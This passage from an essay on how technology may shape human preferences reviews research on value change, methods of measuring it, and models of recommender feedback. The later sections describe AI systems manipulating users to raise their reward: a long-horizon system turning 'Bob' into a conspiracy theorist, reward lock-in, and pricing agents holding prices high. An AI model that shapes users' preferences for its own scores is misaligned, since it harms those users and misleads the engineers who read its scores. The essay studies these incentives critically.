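The other mechanism, imitative incentive learning, needs no reward. Children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned them a plastic disc, but the discs had no effect on their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. When they returned to the task, the discs improved their performance. In Rigoli and Lennon's interpretation, the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and began to want them too.

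This experiment is less conclusive than the one with rats because it has no equivalent of the lithium chloride step. The children may only have inferred that discs were a means to something else, such as a later treat or an adult's approval. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to convince the children that discs led to nothing, then see whether the children still worked to get them.

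Rigoli and Lennon apply both mechanisms, conditioned reinforcement and imitation, to history. In their account, a society's structure, including its technology, determines what people experience alongside rewards and punishments. A French serf whose lord punished disobedience would come to value obedience in itself. When the structure changes, conditioned reinforcement changes people's values, but imitation slows the change because most of the people they can imitate still hold the old values. They speculate that this is why many people in the English textile trade resisted new machinery at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when a smaller number of employers had already come to value innovation and efficiency.

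Rigoli and Lennon's theory contradicts the theory that an archer cares about accurate aim only as a means to food. That theory implies that he would stop shooting if the animals he hunts disappeared for good, whereas Rigoli and Lennon's implies that he might keep shooting at targets for the rest of his life.

In his survey article *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that economic institutions such as markets and workplaces also influence which preferences people develop. They do so, he argued, by determining whom people deal with, which behaviour is rewarded and how children learn. Economists, by contrast, usually take preferences as given and ask how well markets satisfy them. Bowles's evidence included research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn and others in the United States, Japan and Poland, which found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work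 placed more value on self-direction elsewhere in life, including in their children.

If Bowles is right, a technology could change people's values by changing their jobs, even if they never used it at home. But people who are already independent may choose jobs that let them work independently. And a father who has seen self-direction rewarded at work may encourage it in his daughter because he thinks it will get her a better job. In that case, he has learned that self-direction is useful rather than come to value it for its own sake.

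### Machines in cultural evolution

Researchers who study culture as an evolving system ask how cultural traits arise, spread and survive. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines now affect all three processes, called variation, transmission and selection. Machines produce new traits, such as game strategies. Chatbots pass on what people have written, and some help revive dying languages. Recommender systems select what people see and whom they learn from.

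Their clearest evidence concerns variation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it played a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional play, measured with a later program, had barely improved since 1950 but rose suddenly after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and also found moves new to both humans and machines.

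Machine discoveries don't always last, though. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solution, and the people who learned after them did not keep using it. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, found that such strategies could persist if, among other conditions, people could learn them, teach them and see that they worked.

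These are all changes in means, since Go players wanted to win before AlphaGo and still do. Selection is more relevant to preferences. Brinkmann and colleagues write that recommender systems have so far shaped users' preferences implicitly, for example through the position of items in a list, and that language models may add explicit persuasion. But an item's position affects how noticeable it is, and a user who clicks on the top item may not like it any more than before. Brinkmann and colleagues also describe how people influence chatbots, since training on people's ratings pushes chatbots to please them.

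Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture, a contrast they take from Donald MacKenzie's work on finance. As a mirror, a model helps researchers see what a culture is like. For example, researchers used GPT-3, trained on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic, to predict how Republicans and Democrats would later argue about vaccine mandates. As an engine, the same kind of model writes, recommends and persuades. Both uses rely on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Within about a year of its publication, Google had used it to represent text and OpenAI to generate text.

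From this they derive what they playfully call an uncertainty principle: the more precisely AI can measure a culture's current state, the less reliably it can forecast how the culture will change. A pollster who finds a new cluster of voters will advise campaigns to write messages for them. If the messages work, the voters' opinions shift and the pollster's data is out of date.

The pollster's problem is real, but the general principle seems doubtful, because an engine could also make a culture more predictable by leading everyone to the same few outputs. Guilbeault and colleagues themselves cite evidence that scientists who adopt AI explore a narrower range of topics.

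They also write that AI systems acting as go-betweens "do not merely transmit human preferences but reshape the equilibria those preferences can reach". An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and the same preferences can support several. This claim differs from the shaping account because the equilibrium can change while people's preferences stay the same. In one study they cite, AI agents that set prices for competing sellers kept prices high without any explicit agreement. Shoppers facing those prices would buy less even though they liked the goods as much as before.

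### Determinism and vagueness

Critics often accuse such theories of technological determinism, the view that a technology has its effects whatever people and institutions do. McLuhan is the most open to this charge. He says that the railway had its effects in tropical and northern countries alike, and his phrase "without any resistance" implies that people can do little but submit. Yet he also reports, following Alexis de Tocqueville, that print made the French uniform, while England's common law and Parliament kept print culture from taking complete hold there. If institutions can limit the effects of print, knowing the medium is not enough to predict what its effects will be.

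The charge of determinism mostly does not apply to later theorists. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) argues that technologies are never value-neutral, but that everyone who designs or uses one helps shape its moral meaning. Verbeek holds that freedom consists in how people relate to the things that shape them. For example, expectant parents can use a prenatal scan only to learn the due date, use it to prepare for a disabled child while refusing amniocentesis, take every test, or decline the scan. In Rigoli and Lennon's account, people's values in turn change the structure of society, and Guilbeault and colleagues explicitly reject "naive determinism".

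This flexibility can make a theory vague. I think vagueness seriously weakens some of these theories, but it isn't a fair complaint against all of them.

Verbeek allows that ultrasound may either encourage or discourage abortion, so his theory would fit a rise, a fall or no change in the number of abortions. McLuhan called print a "hot" medium and television a "cool" one, but according to the *Introduction to the MIT Press Edition* of his book, hardly any critics were sure what he meant.

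Rigoli and Lennon deliberately leave "social structure" vague, which makes their historical examples hard to test, because some change in society precedes almost any change in values. Their account of learning is much more precise, because it implies that people will keep seeking some things after those things stop leading to anything else they want. Work on machine culture may also be becoming more precise. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call AI both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, but they also propose to simulate how culture spreads when recommender systems have different objectives, and to run trials that compare engagement with diversity.

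The transmission and shaping accounts make different predictions about the situations below. Stigler and Becker could attribute any of the results to a hidden difference in skill, so the predictions assume that researchers have measured people's skills as well as their knowledge.

| Situation | Transmission account | Shaping account |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a group with similar tastes uses a technology, and everyone learns the same facts and skills | Users and non-users choose alike | Users may choose differently |
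| A sign or token stops leading to anything else that people want, and they know it | They lose interest in it | Some of them still seek it |
| People find out that what they learned from a medium was false | They return to their earlier choices | Part of the change may remain |
| Two media convey the same facts, one in words and one in images | The effects are the same once people have taken in the facts | The effects may differ |

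## How a change in preference can be measured

The woman who took up documentaries may have changed her beliefs or her preferences, and her viewing record alone can't show which, because many combinations of beliefs and preferences fit the same choices. Economists call this an identification problem.

### One choice, two explanations

Suppose a man has a secure job, worth 5 to him, and an offer from a start-up. The new job would be worth 10 if the firm survived and 0 if it failed. He thinks the firm has a 0.4 chance of surviving, so the offer is worth 4 (0.4 × 10) and he turns it down. Over the next month he talks about his career with an AI assistant, and when a similar offer arrives he takes it. He may now think the chance of survival is 0.6. Or he may still think it is 0.4 but want that kind of work more, so that a job at a surviving firm is worth 15 to him. Either way, the offer is now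 worth 6 (0.6 × 10 or 0.4 × 15).

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to show how economists can misread preferences from choices. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out what a purely selfish proposer would do if the sum were $10 and the proposer believed that the chance of acceptance rose from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for an offer of $5. In his example, the proposer thinks an offer of $4 has a two-in-three chance of acceptance, so it would bring in $4 on average (two thirds of the remaining $6). An offer of $5 is certain to leave the proposer with $5, so a selfish proposer splits the money evenly, just as a fair-minded one with the same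 beliefs would.

If the selfish man thought that even an offer of nothing had a 50% chance of being accepted, he would offer only $2.50. So if he became more pessimistic about other players, he might double his offer, and an experimenter who saw only the offers would probably say that he had become fairer.

### Asking people what they believe

Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities, and to analyse the answers together with their choices. Economists have increasingly asked such questions in surveys since the early 1990s, for example by asking workers how likely they are to lose their jobs. The usual alternative is to assume that people's expectations are correct, which Manski considers hopelessly optimistic because ordinary people face the same problems of inference as economists. The assumption can also lead economists to misjudge what people want. If students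 ignore their own ability when they guess what a degree will earn them, an economist who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

Suppose a researcher had asked the man both times how likely the firm was to survive. If he said 0.4 each time, his refusal would show that a job at a surviving firm was worth less than 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 to him, and his later acceptance would show that it is now worth more than that, so his preferences would have changed. If his second answer was 0.6, his acceptance would show only that the job is worth more than 5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 8.3, which is consistent with the original value of 10. He might also have come to value the job more, but one choice is not enough to tell.

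A series of choices with stated odds is more sensitive. The researcher varies the firm's chance of survival until the man is indifferent between the two jobs. With his original preferences, he is indifferent when the chance is one in two. If he has come to want the start-up job more, he is indifferent at one in three. The same shift would occur if the start-up job were still worth 10 to him and the secure job had fallen from 5 to 3.3. The method measures how much he wants one thing relative to another, which is all that "preference" means here.

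Stated odds only work if people accept them. A man who hears that four in ten such firms survive may still think his will be one of the four, so it makes sense to ask for his own estimate even after giving everyone the same figures.

People may answer such questions carelessly, so economists would usually rather watch them bet. But bets raise the identification problem again. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) explains that a researcher can infer beliefs from bets only by assuming that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens. Suppose the man is indifferent between winning £100 if the firm fails and winning £100 if it survives. He seems to think both outcomes equally likely. But if he would be out of work after a failure, and money would then be worth twice as much to him, he must think failure has only a one-in-three chance. Economists have proposed ways around this problem,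 mostly using more complicated kinds of data, but haven't agreed on a standard one.

### Questionnaires about values

Someone's choices between jobs are weak evidence of whether he cares more about achievement in general than he used to. Psychologists measure that with questionnaires, and one of the best established is based on Schwartz's theory of values. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues distinguish nineteen values and arrange them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who cares about one tends to care about the next, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The nineteen values fall into four groups. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, tradition, conformity), and self-enhancement (achievement, power) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature).

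The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a fictitious person of the respondent's own gender in one sentence. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how much they resemble the person, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average from her scores. The adjusted scores show only how she rates each value relative to her others, so one can fall even if its original rating stays the same. Suppose a woman scores 4 on openness, 3 on self-enhancement, 4 on conservation and 5 on self-transcendence. Her average is 4 (treating the groups as equal in size), so her adjusted scores are 0, −1, 0 and +1. If her self-enhancement score later rises to 5 and nothing else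 changes, her average becomes 4.5 and her adjusted scores become −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The drop in her adjusted self-transcendence score could easily be misread as a loss of concern for others, although she rated those portraits exactly as before.

The questionnaire works reasonably well across countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. But reliability varied between values in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature, where 1 means no random error.

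Beliefs about means affect these scores less than they affect choices, because the portraits mostly describe goals. But the scores also depend on beliefs about oneself. If a chatbot tells a man that he sounds ambitious, he may decide that he resembles the ambitious portraits without changing how he lives. The circle is also too coarse to capture most tastes. A woman who comes to love documentaries might score the same as before on all nineteen values.

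### Ratings, choices and stakes

Ratings and rankings of particular things can pick up narrower changes, but they are noisy. In an experiment from Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, 40 people ranked 15 art prints twice in one session. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, and nobody produced the same order twice. A researcher who had shown them an advertisement between the rankings might have wrongly attributed some of the changes to it.

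In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) add that participants usually rate things they will never receive, on very little information, such as holiday destinations described only by name. Alós-Ferrer and Granic prefer real choices between lotteries with stated odds and prizes. Participants in their experiment knew they would play out one of the lotteries they chose, for a few pounds, so they had a reason to choose carefully. Stated odds also leave little room for differences in belief. But researchers can't offer anyone a career, a friendship or a form of government this way.

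A researcher can estimate how strongly someone prefers one item to another by having them choose between the two repeatedly and counting how often they pick each. However, people's preferences may change during the measurement. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants made a long series of choices among a few items. The best explanation of their later choices was that an item gained value for them each time they chose it and lost value each time they rejected it.

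When people's actual choices are observed in uncontrolled settings, it can help to combine them with hypothetical choices. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, Meango, Henry and Mourifie (2025) use people's answers about imaginary scenarios to estimate hidden differences between those people, and correct for these differences when analysing their actual choices. This could be useful for studying technology, because people who adopt a new app often already differ from those who don't.

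### Behaviour logs and the distance between preferences

Companies have far more data than any laboratory, since they record what millions of users watch, click on and skip. But as with the Netflix data, users' tastes may already reflect past recommendations. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, point out that when a recommender's predictions improve, it may therefore have learned what its users like, or it may have changed what they like into something easier to predict.

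Logs also reflect what people are shown, not only what they prefer. Suppose a service shows the woman 20 documentaries and 80 comedies in one month, and 60 documentaries and 40 comedies in the next, and she watches half of each kind both times. Documentaries rise from 20% to 60% of her viewing, although she is no more inclined than before to play one when the service shows it to her.

To say how far preferences have moved, researchers can treat them as a probability distribution over the options and calculate a distance between the distributions before and after. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

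$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that she picks option $i$ before, $q_i$ is the probability afterwards, and $m_i$ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common.

For the woman's viewing, $P$ is (0.2, 0.8), $Q$ is (0.6, 0.4) and the averages are (0.4, 0.6). The first sum is $0.2\log_2(0.2/0.4)+0.8\log_2(0.8/0.6)\approx 0.132$ and the second is $0.6\log_2(0.6/0.4)+0.4\log_2(0.4/0.6)\approx 0.117$. The distance is the average of the two sums, about 0.12. But if the researcher compares how readily she plays each kind of film when the service shows it to her, the distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in both months and the distance is 0, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the researcher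 estimates her preferences.

The distance also doesn't show which way she moved, so it would be the same if she had moved from documentaries to comedies. It treats all options as equally different, so a move between two wildlife series counts as much as a move from wildlife to horror. And because the distance can't be negative, chance differences don't average out to zero. Someone with no fixed preference might watch documentaries on four evenings out of ten and then on six out of ten, a distance of about 0.03. Researchers therefore need to know how large the distance would have been without the technology. Carroll and colleagues, whose work the next section describes, estimate this for recommender systems.

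### When asking creates the preference

All of this assumes that people already have a ranking for researchers to find. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people often form a preference only when asked for it. Their answer then depends on how the researcher asks.

Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had participants choose between two bets and later put a price on each. They repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with bets such as these:

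| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers chose a safer bet and a long shot about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot, so their preference seemed to depend on whether they were choosing or pricing.

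Slovic's explanation is that people thinking of a price start from the amounts they could win, because a price is also an amount of money. Kim, Seligman and Kable tracked eye movements during similar tasks and found that people looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money.

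The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings but confirmed them. Later economists eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have worked out what they had wanted all along, or they may have settled on any consistent ranking that stopped them losing money.

The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. A study that had people choose before using an AI system and fill in figures afterwards could therefore find a large change in preferences that the system didn't cause.

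Using the same questions both times avoids that mistake, and a control group that also answers them shows how much the questions change people's answers. But this method doesn't establish that people have a fixed ranking. Kanwal and Tran conclude from this research that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. A technology could intervene in a similar way. If an assistant converted every option into dollars, its users might give more weight to money while using it, as the gamblers did when naming prices. If they kept thinking in dollars after closing it, the assistant would have changed how they form preferences, which is one thing the shaping account predicts.

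### When choosing only seems to change preferences

Psychologists have long believed that people come to like things more because they chose them. This effect would matter for any system that prompts people to make many small choices. The evidence came mainly from the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rank a set of goods, choose between two that they ranked close together, and rank the whole set again. Typically the item they chose moves up and the one they rejected moves down. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they turned down, and adjust their preferences to reduce that discomfort.

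Chen and Risen argued that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Because rankings are noisy, a choice gives extra information about what someone wanted all along. Suppose that 100 people choose between the prints they ranked 7th and 9th. When they rank the prints again, the 75 who chose their 7th print put it three places ahead of the other, and the 25 who chose their 9th print put it one place ahead. On average the 7th print still leads by two places (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2), so the group's average preference is the same as before. But researchers measured how far each person's rankings moved in favour of the print they chose, which is one place for 75 people and three places for 25. They would have reported the average of 1.5 places as a change in preference.

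A study of four-year-olds contained the same mistake in a simpler form. Each child seemed to like three things equally. She picked one (A) over another (B), then chose between B and the third (C). Only 37% chose B, compared with 53% of children who had received A at random instead of choosing it. The researchers concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably has one of three rankings: ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of them, so only about a third of such children should pick B even if their preferences never change.

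To find out how much of the effect was real, Chen and Risen had some participants choose between the two prints before the second ranking and others after it. A choice made after the ranking couldn't have influenced it. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the prints moved apart by 2.20 places among those who had already chosen and by 1.75 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, with 100 people who knew they would receive the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. About half the movement in that experiment might therefore have been a real effect of choosing, though the evidence was marginal.

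In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that the general theorem Chen and Risen built on this argument is wrong as stated, but recovered part of it. The two experiments don't depend on the theorem.

Studies with corrected designs have since found a moderate effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) that avoid the artefact and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49).

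Alós-Ferrer and Granic, however, found no effect of earlier choices on later ones when they used lotteries for real money. They randomly paired each target lottery with one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so that nearly everyone chose or rejected the target for reasons unrelated to taste. Participants then made eight choices, each between a target and a new lottery. Among the 586 who had never picked a plainly worse lottery, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them.

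Both results can be right. Most free-choice studies involve giving something up, whereas nobody sacrifices anything by rejecting a plainly worse lottery. People probably also have firmer views on exact sums of money than on paintings they have just seen, and Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most when those preferences are weak or uncertain. Much of what a video feed offers is unfamiliar, like the paintings, so its users' choices may well affect their tastes. But a researcher can't show this by comparing users who clicked on recommended documentaries with users who scrolled past, since those who clicked probably already liked documentaries more.

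### Designing an experiment

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tried to deal with most of these problems in an experiment on AI assistants. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner likes the city they live in. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of the PVQ-RR, so nobody saw the same portrait twice. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text about it that the same three models had helped produce.

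Random assignment decided who talked and who read. Without it, people who like to talk problems over with a chatbot might have had different values from the start. The reading group also went through everything else that could affect the scores, including thinking about a dilemma, writing advice and answering questions about values. Rahman and colleagues therefore compared changes:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{talkers after}-\text{talkers before})-(\text{readers after}-\text{readers before})$$

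If talkers moved 0.5 points towards personal goals and readers moved 0.2, for example, the conversation would get credit for 0.3.

The two groups received somewhat different content, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of interaction. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the live models could raise new ones. In a stricter control, each reader would read the transcript of another participant's conversation. Because the readers also saw AI-written text, the experiment can't measure the assistants' effect relative to no AI at all.

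Everyone handled the third dilemma without AI, so it served as both the follow-up and the test without the system. By then, the shift that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared. But the whole session typically took about half an hour, so the third dilemma came only minutes after the others, and it is unclear whether the shift faded with time or a new dilemma brought other values to mind. Giving some participants the third dilemma immediately and others a week later would help to separate these explanations. A long delay alone wouldn't, because participants would also have had a week of other influences, although random assignment should make those similar across groups.

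Participants who guess what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want. Rahman and colleagues told their participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI models, and revealed its real purpose only at the end. They also instructed the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any value, which gave participants fewer cues about which answers to give. Participants could still work out the purpose, because they filled in three questionnaires about what matters to people like them and talked to a chatbot in between. Researchers can check for this by asking participants what they thought the study was about before revealing it, and then seeing whether the effect remains among those who did not guess.

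## Formal models and simulations of systems that influence their users

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about half an hour, but people use the same recommender or assistant for years. To work out what could happen over so many interactions, researchers make assumptions about how people's preferences respond to a system and calculate what follows. The results can show that a certain kind of system would change its users if those assumptions were true, but not that the assumptions are true.

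### The feedback loop

A recommender and its user go round a loop. The system shows an item, the user plays it or ignores it, her preferences shift slightly as a result, and the system updates its estimate of what she likes before choosing the next item. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled the shift in preferences with a simple rule. A user has some level of interest in each item, which rises when she clicks on the item and falls when she sees it and doesn't click. One version of the rule is

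$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_t}},\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\mu_t+\delta & \text{if she plays it}\\ \mu_t-\delta & \text{if she ignores it}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_t$ is her interest in round $t$, $p_t$ is the chance that she plays the item, and $\delta$ is the size of each shift. On average, her interest changes by $\delta(2p_t-1)$ each time she sees the item, so it tends to grow if she is more likely than not to play it and to shrink otherwise.

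Suppose that the woman with the streaming service starts with an interest of 0.5 in documentaries and 0.4 in comedies, that $\delta$ is 1, and that her interest always moves by the average amount. Each evening the service shows her one film of the kind she is more likely to play.

| Evening | Interest in documentaries | Chance she plays a documentary | Chance she would play a comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
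| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 83% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.27 | 91% | 60% |

The service optimises only for the next click, but a gap of 2 percentage points grows to 31 in four evenings. Her interest in comedies would have grown in the same way if the service had shown her any.

Early luck can also matter, because under the full rule her interest moves by a whole step each evening. Two women might both start with an interest of 0 in documentaries and comedies, which gives them a 50% chance of playing either. One plays the first documentary, and her chance of playing the next rises to 73%. The other is tired and skips it, so her chance drops to 27% and the service switches to comedies. If their tastes end up different, the service will have helped to create the difference.

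Jiang and colleagues distinguished two effects that people often confuse, the echo chamber, in which a user's own interests become stronger, and the filter bubble, in which the system shows her a narrower range of items. In simulations of five recommenders, users' interests narrowed to the top five items under every recommender except one that chose at random. Interests still drifted slowly under that one, which fits the model's rule that any item a user sees moves her interest up or down.

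Researchers at Facebook found something similar in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). They assumed that users drift slightly towards recommendations that match their taste and away from those that don't, and proved that preferences then never settle. In their simulations, the chance that a user liked an item moved towards 1 if it started above one half and towards 0 if it started below. This happened faster when the system left less to chance. Even if only a small share of the available videos were objectionable, a user with some initial liking for them would see more and more. (When Facebook ranked borderline nudity lower for real users who saw a lot of it, engagement rose by 2%, but this didn't test whether their tastes had drifted.)

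Both results depend on the assumption that people come to like what they choose. The free-choice experiments give it some support, but people also get bored. If each film the woman played lowered her interest in its kind by 0.2, and her interest recovered when she watched something else, the same next-click system would alternate between documentaries and comedies. "Interest" also covers more than preference here, since $\mu$ would rise even if she had only learned that documentaries are good.

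### Why planning ahead adds an incentive

A recommender that optimises for the next click changes users' tastes only as a side effect. Some newer recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. The number of steps is called the horizon. With a long horizon, the system can increase its total reward by showing a user something she likes less tonight if that makes her easier to please next month.

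Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to his original state. Bob scores each action according to what he wants at that moment:

| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
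|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over $H$ steps, a system that never influences Bob collects $10H$. A system that always influences him collects −100 for the first step, when he still objects, and +100 for every later one, for a total of $100H-200$.

| Horizon | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
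| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob raises the system's scores from the third step onwards. Nobody programmed the system to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and an engineer who saw only the scores would conclude that it was serving Bob well.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with one possible, irreversible change in what a person wants. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change. It will do so however strongly the person objects beforehand, because a long enough run of higher scores afterward outweighs any initial loss.

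Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps or a long time to benefit the system. But clickbait gets an immediate click and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a short horizon has a reason to use it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

In another simulation, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh assumed that seeing opposing political views makes people more polarised. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) recounts that a simple reinforcement learning system then learned to polarise its users without being told to. Sparr then trained systems with deliberate incentives to manipulate users, but cautioned that his simulation was not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or is even possible with current methods.

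### Whose preferences should count

To study such cases in general, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard tool, the Markov decision process, which has states of the world $s$, actions $a$, a transition function and a single reward function. Their dynamic reward model adds a set of "cognitive states" $\theta$ that the person can be in, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function now covers both:

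$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

An action can therefore change how the person evaluates things as well as the things themselves.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because he originally wants never to be shown conspiracy theories, but would want always to be shown them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Designers have to decide which reward function should be used to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

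| Objective | Which preferences score each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards a system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the system changed it |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
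| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has at that step, with a horizon of one | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

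Final reward is even more permissive of influence than real-time reward. With a horizon of one step, leaving Bob alone scores 10 and influencing him scores 100, because he does the scoring after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

A system scored by Bob's initial preferences gains nothing from making him easier to please, but it can be rewarded for stopping him from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep him one, and to influence him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The same objective can also lead a system to change people. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all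 to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, although he would then score every step at −10.

ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, requires that no reward function the person could come to have rates the system worse than doing nothing. It then selects a policy for which no alternative would raise one of these ratings without lowering another. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the first test. The second test rules it out whenever another policy would make one version of the person better off and none worse off, but they are probably right that such policies are rare in practice, and for Bob there are none.

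A further example suggests that looking for a ninth objective wouldn't help. Diana is lying on the sofa looking at her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so a system whose objective depends only on the scores would treat them the same way, yet many people would want it to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

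An obvious objection is that the numbers omit what matters, such as Bob ending up with false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could write one for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

The reply also reveals a weakness in the example as evidence that technology changes people's ends. Bob may still want what he wanted before, such as to know what is really going on, but have acquired false beliefs about where to find it. In the dynamic reward model, a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a change in beliefs alone a change in reward, but say that current methods of learning what people want don't separate the two. Their model therefore shows an incentive to change users in whatever way raises the scores,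 whether or not this changes their ends.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

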